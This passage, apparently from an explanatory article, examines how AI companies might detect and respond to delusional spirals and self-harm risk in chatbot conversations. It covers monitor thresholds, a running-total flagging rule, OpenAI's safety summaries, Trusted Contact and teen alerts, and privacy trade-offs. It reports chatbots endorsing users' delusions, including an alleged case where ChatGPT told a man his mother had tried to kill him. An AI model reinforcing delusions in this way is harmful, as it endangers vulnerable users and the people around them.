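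This was a secondary probe, and the main one did only slightly better, catching two of the 38. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts at a task, while the threshold was applied to cases of up to ten attempts. Gao had also planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the result as having insufficient support. The result is still a good reason to ask how many real cases a monitor catches at the threshold a company would use.

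Two of Gao's monitors also exceeded their intended false alarm rate of 10% on new test material, reaching 18.7% and 20.0%. At the stricter threshold, the text monitor raised two false alarms, both in tasks involving the workplace app Slack. It wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of harmless cases overall. Two alarms are very few, but they illustrate how an average can hide a much higher rate in one group.

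Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless conversations. The formula that gives 299 independent conversations for a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 5,350 for 0.056%, the rate at which half the flags are right. Many of those conversations would have to be very long for the threshold to be useful for spirals.

### Adding up evidence over turns

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for evidence to accumulate. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on chatbot safety in mental health, argues for judging the course of a conversation, because risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

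One simple rule keeps a running total. After each reply, it adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary conversation, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative:

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

The table applies an allowance of 4 and a flag at 6 to the surveyor's conversation, using the scores from the earlier example, and to a novelist's chat with one eerie scene.

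| Turn | Surveyor's score | Running total | Novelist's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 (flag) | 2 | 0 |

A rule that flagged any single reply scoring 8 or more would have flagged the novelist at turn 3 and the surveyor only at turn 9. The running total flags the surveyor at turn 7 and does not flag the novelist. It can also catch slow trends that an average misses. If every reply scored 4.5, a four-reply average would never reach 5, but the total would grow by 0.5 a turn and raise a flag after 12 turns. An explicit threat or statement of suicidal intent still needs a separate rule that triggers an immediate response.

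The allowance and threshold should depend on how rare the problem is. At a rate of 0.07%, the odds that a given user is a real case start at about 1 to 1,430. If each worrying reply is twice as likely in a spiral as in a harmless conversation, it takes 11 such replies to make a real case more likely than not, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 2¹¹ is 2,048. This assumes that every reply is new evidence. If the replies all continue the same story, the monitor is counting repeated agreement as independent confirmation, as the surveyor did.

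OpenAI has deployed a way to carry evidence between chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover a delusional belief such as one about messages in rivers.

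In OpenAI's internal tests, the wider update that included the summaries improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how many unsafe replies remain. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later, unrelated chat.

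### Changing the reply or the model

In the million-user example, a company that acts on every flag affects about 18 wrongly flagged users for each real case it reaches. That ratio may be acceptable if the response is a slightly more careful reply, but it would be hard to justify for a message to someone's family. The company therefore needs stronger evidence for more intrusive responses.

Changing the chatbot's reply is the least intrusive option. When a monitor flags a conversation, the company can give the chatbot new instructions or change the model's activations directly, as in activation capping. OpenAI published an example in which a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people he could talk to. Much of that reply would still be kind and sensible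 if he were anxious rather than psychotic.

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its policy in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms. On a set of difficult conversations about such symptoms, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so experts often differ about the best reply.

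More recent results look better. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a 1% failure rate would still give a 63% chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 100 replies. All of these tests measure what the model writes, not whether fewer people came to harm.

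A company can also move a flagged conversation to a safer model. OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations in 2025 but hasn't given a separate figure for its effect. Switching models may help more than giving the same model a new instruction, since models differ widely in how often they endorse delusions. But it could also harm someone who believes the chatbot is a person. Alex Taylor reportedly believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious entity inside its software, and a sudden change of voice might seem to confirm such a belief. Telling the user beforehand would reduce that risk.

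### Breaks and crisis lines

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. These reminders could help with lost sleep, which preceded or accompanied many of the documented episodes, and they do little harm to healthy users. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* in The Indian Express, OpenAI reported this month that teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared.

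OpenAI's figure has no comparison group. Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, so the reminder may have had little effect. OpenAI could measure this by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long chats and comparing how soon chats ended with and without it. It would also need to check whether users came back soon afterward.

A crisis line suits people who know they are in danger, so it is a poor match for someone who is elated about a discovery and sees no reason to call. Repeated referrals may not be enough for a suicidal person either. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before his death. The number of referrals is therefore a weak measure of safety. A company would need to know how many people contacted the service and whether it helped them.

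### Trusted contacts and human review

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the most direct link yet between a flag and another person. An adult user can name one other adult, who must accept the role. The process then has four steps:

1. An automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
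3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no chat text.

Few people may know that the feature exists. Neither the NPR reporter who tested it nor her editor had seen ChatGPT mention it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When they asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that they were thinking of another app. The feature doesn't yet work in voice chats. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

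Suicide prevention specialists had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a prevention charity, said people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden and may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion. She sees promise in anything that connects people with each other, but wants research on the feature's effect before concluding that it saves lives.

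Trusted Contact does not cover delusions, and extending it to them would create a new danger, because someone who believes they are being persecuted may already suspect the relative who receives the alert. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother had tried to kill him. In a case like that, a message to the mother might warn her, but telling the user about the message could deepen his suspicion. Reviewers would have to read more of the conversation to find out whom the delusion involved before they contacted anyone.

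ChatGPT places users in a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or it estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents can receive safety alerts, but the non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced timely alerts.

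In the test, alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The system may wait for evidence to accumulate, although the test can't confirm this. If so, the delay that protects healthy teenagers from false alarms could also leave a teenager in danger without help for weeks.

Calling the authorities is the most drastic response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that calling them might be "very reasonable" when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company can't reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported at the time that OpenAI had no final policy and hadn't decided which authority to call or how certain it would need to be. A police visit carries risks for someone in a mental health crisis, so a call should require a specific and immediate danger, which a high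 delusion score alone doesn't establish.

### When a wrong flag does harm

Waiting can allow a doubtful idea to become a firm conviction, or a crisis to become fatal. A wrong flag causes a different kind of harm. Consider three people who might trigger a monitor:

- A widow writes to her late husband every evening and asks the chatbot to answer in his style.
- A religious man writes that God spoke to him in prayer.
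- A novelist asks for a prophet's private diary.

If the chatbot tells any of them that they may be psychotic, it insults them and gives them a reason not to confide in it again. The widow might lose a comfort that was doing her no harm. The company would in effect be treating the religious man's faith as a symptom. Some people also have intense "spiritual awakening" experiences with chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* says these can be profound and destabilising but are not recognised as mental illness. Classifying all of these cases as delusions would be wrong, but some of these people could still need help.

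The early response should therefore do little harm if the flag is mistaken. The chatbot can ask the novelist whether the diary is fiction. It can write in the husband's style while making clear that he isn't the one replying. It can discuss the man's prayer without claiming to know what God told him, and ask whether he has been sleeping or has talked to anyone in his congregation. If the answers are reassuring, the score should fall. If the man says that he no longer needs sleep and that the chatbot confirmed his mission, a stronger response is much easier to justify.

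Asking the user a question also produces new evidence that repeatedly scoring similar messages would not. But the chatbot should limit how often it asks, because a novelist who has to explain every chapter is likely to switch to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

### Consent and privacy

Most of these responses require the company to infer something about a user's health. A record that someone scored highly for delusion is sensitive even if the company deletes the transcript and stores only the score. A projection computed from the model's internal signals is also sensitive once the company attaches it to an account. An employer, insurer or hostile relative could misuse either number without seeing a message. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker interviewed by Mills Rodrigo, says clinicians should warn patients about chatbots' privacy weaknesses.

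OpenAI leaves the conversation out of its messages to trusted contacts and doesn't send parents full transcripts with their alerts. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time, but its announcement doesn't specify how long or mention any way for users to read, correct or refuse them. Letting users correct these summaries would be especially useful, given the errors found in OpenAI's own tests.

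Consent is harder to obtain once a spiral has begun. A person who believes that the chatbot is sentient may see any safeguard as an attack on it. Users consent to Trusted Contact in advance, but they can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. Delaying removal would protect some people, though it could also prevent someone from immediately removing a contact who had become abusive.

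Clinicians can help patients make such decisions while they are well. Shah and Morrin suggest exploring a "digital safety plan" with patients that would limit their access to chatbots during acute psychosis. This would not restrict healthy users, because only people with a known risk would have a plan. Most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, so few could already have had a plan written for psychosis. But 24 had a history of outpatient mental health treatment, which suggests a clinician could often have asked about chatbots earlier.
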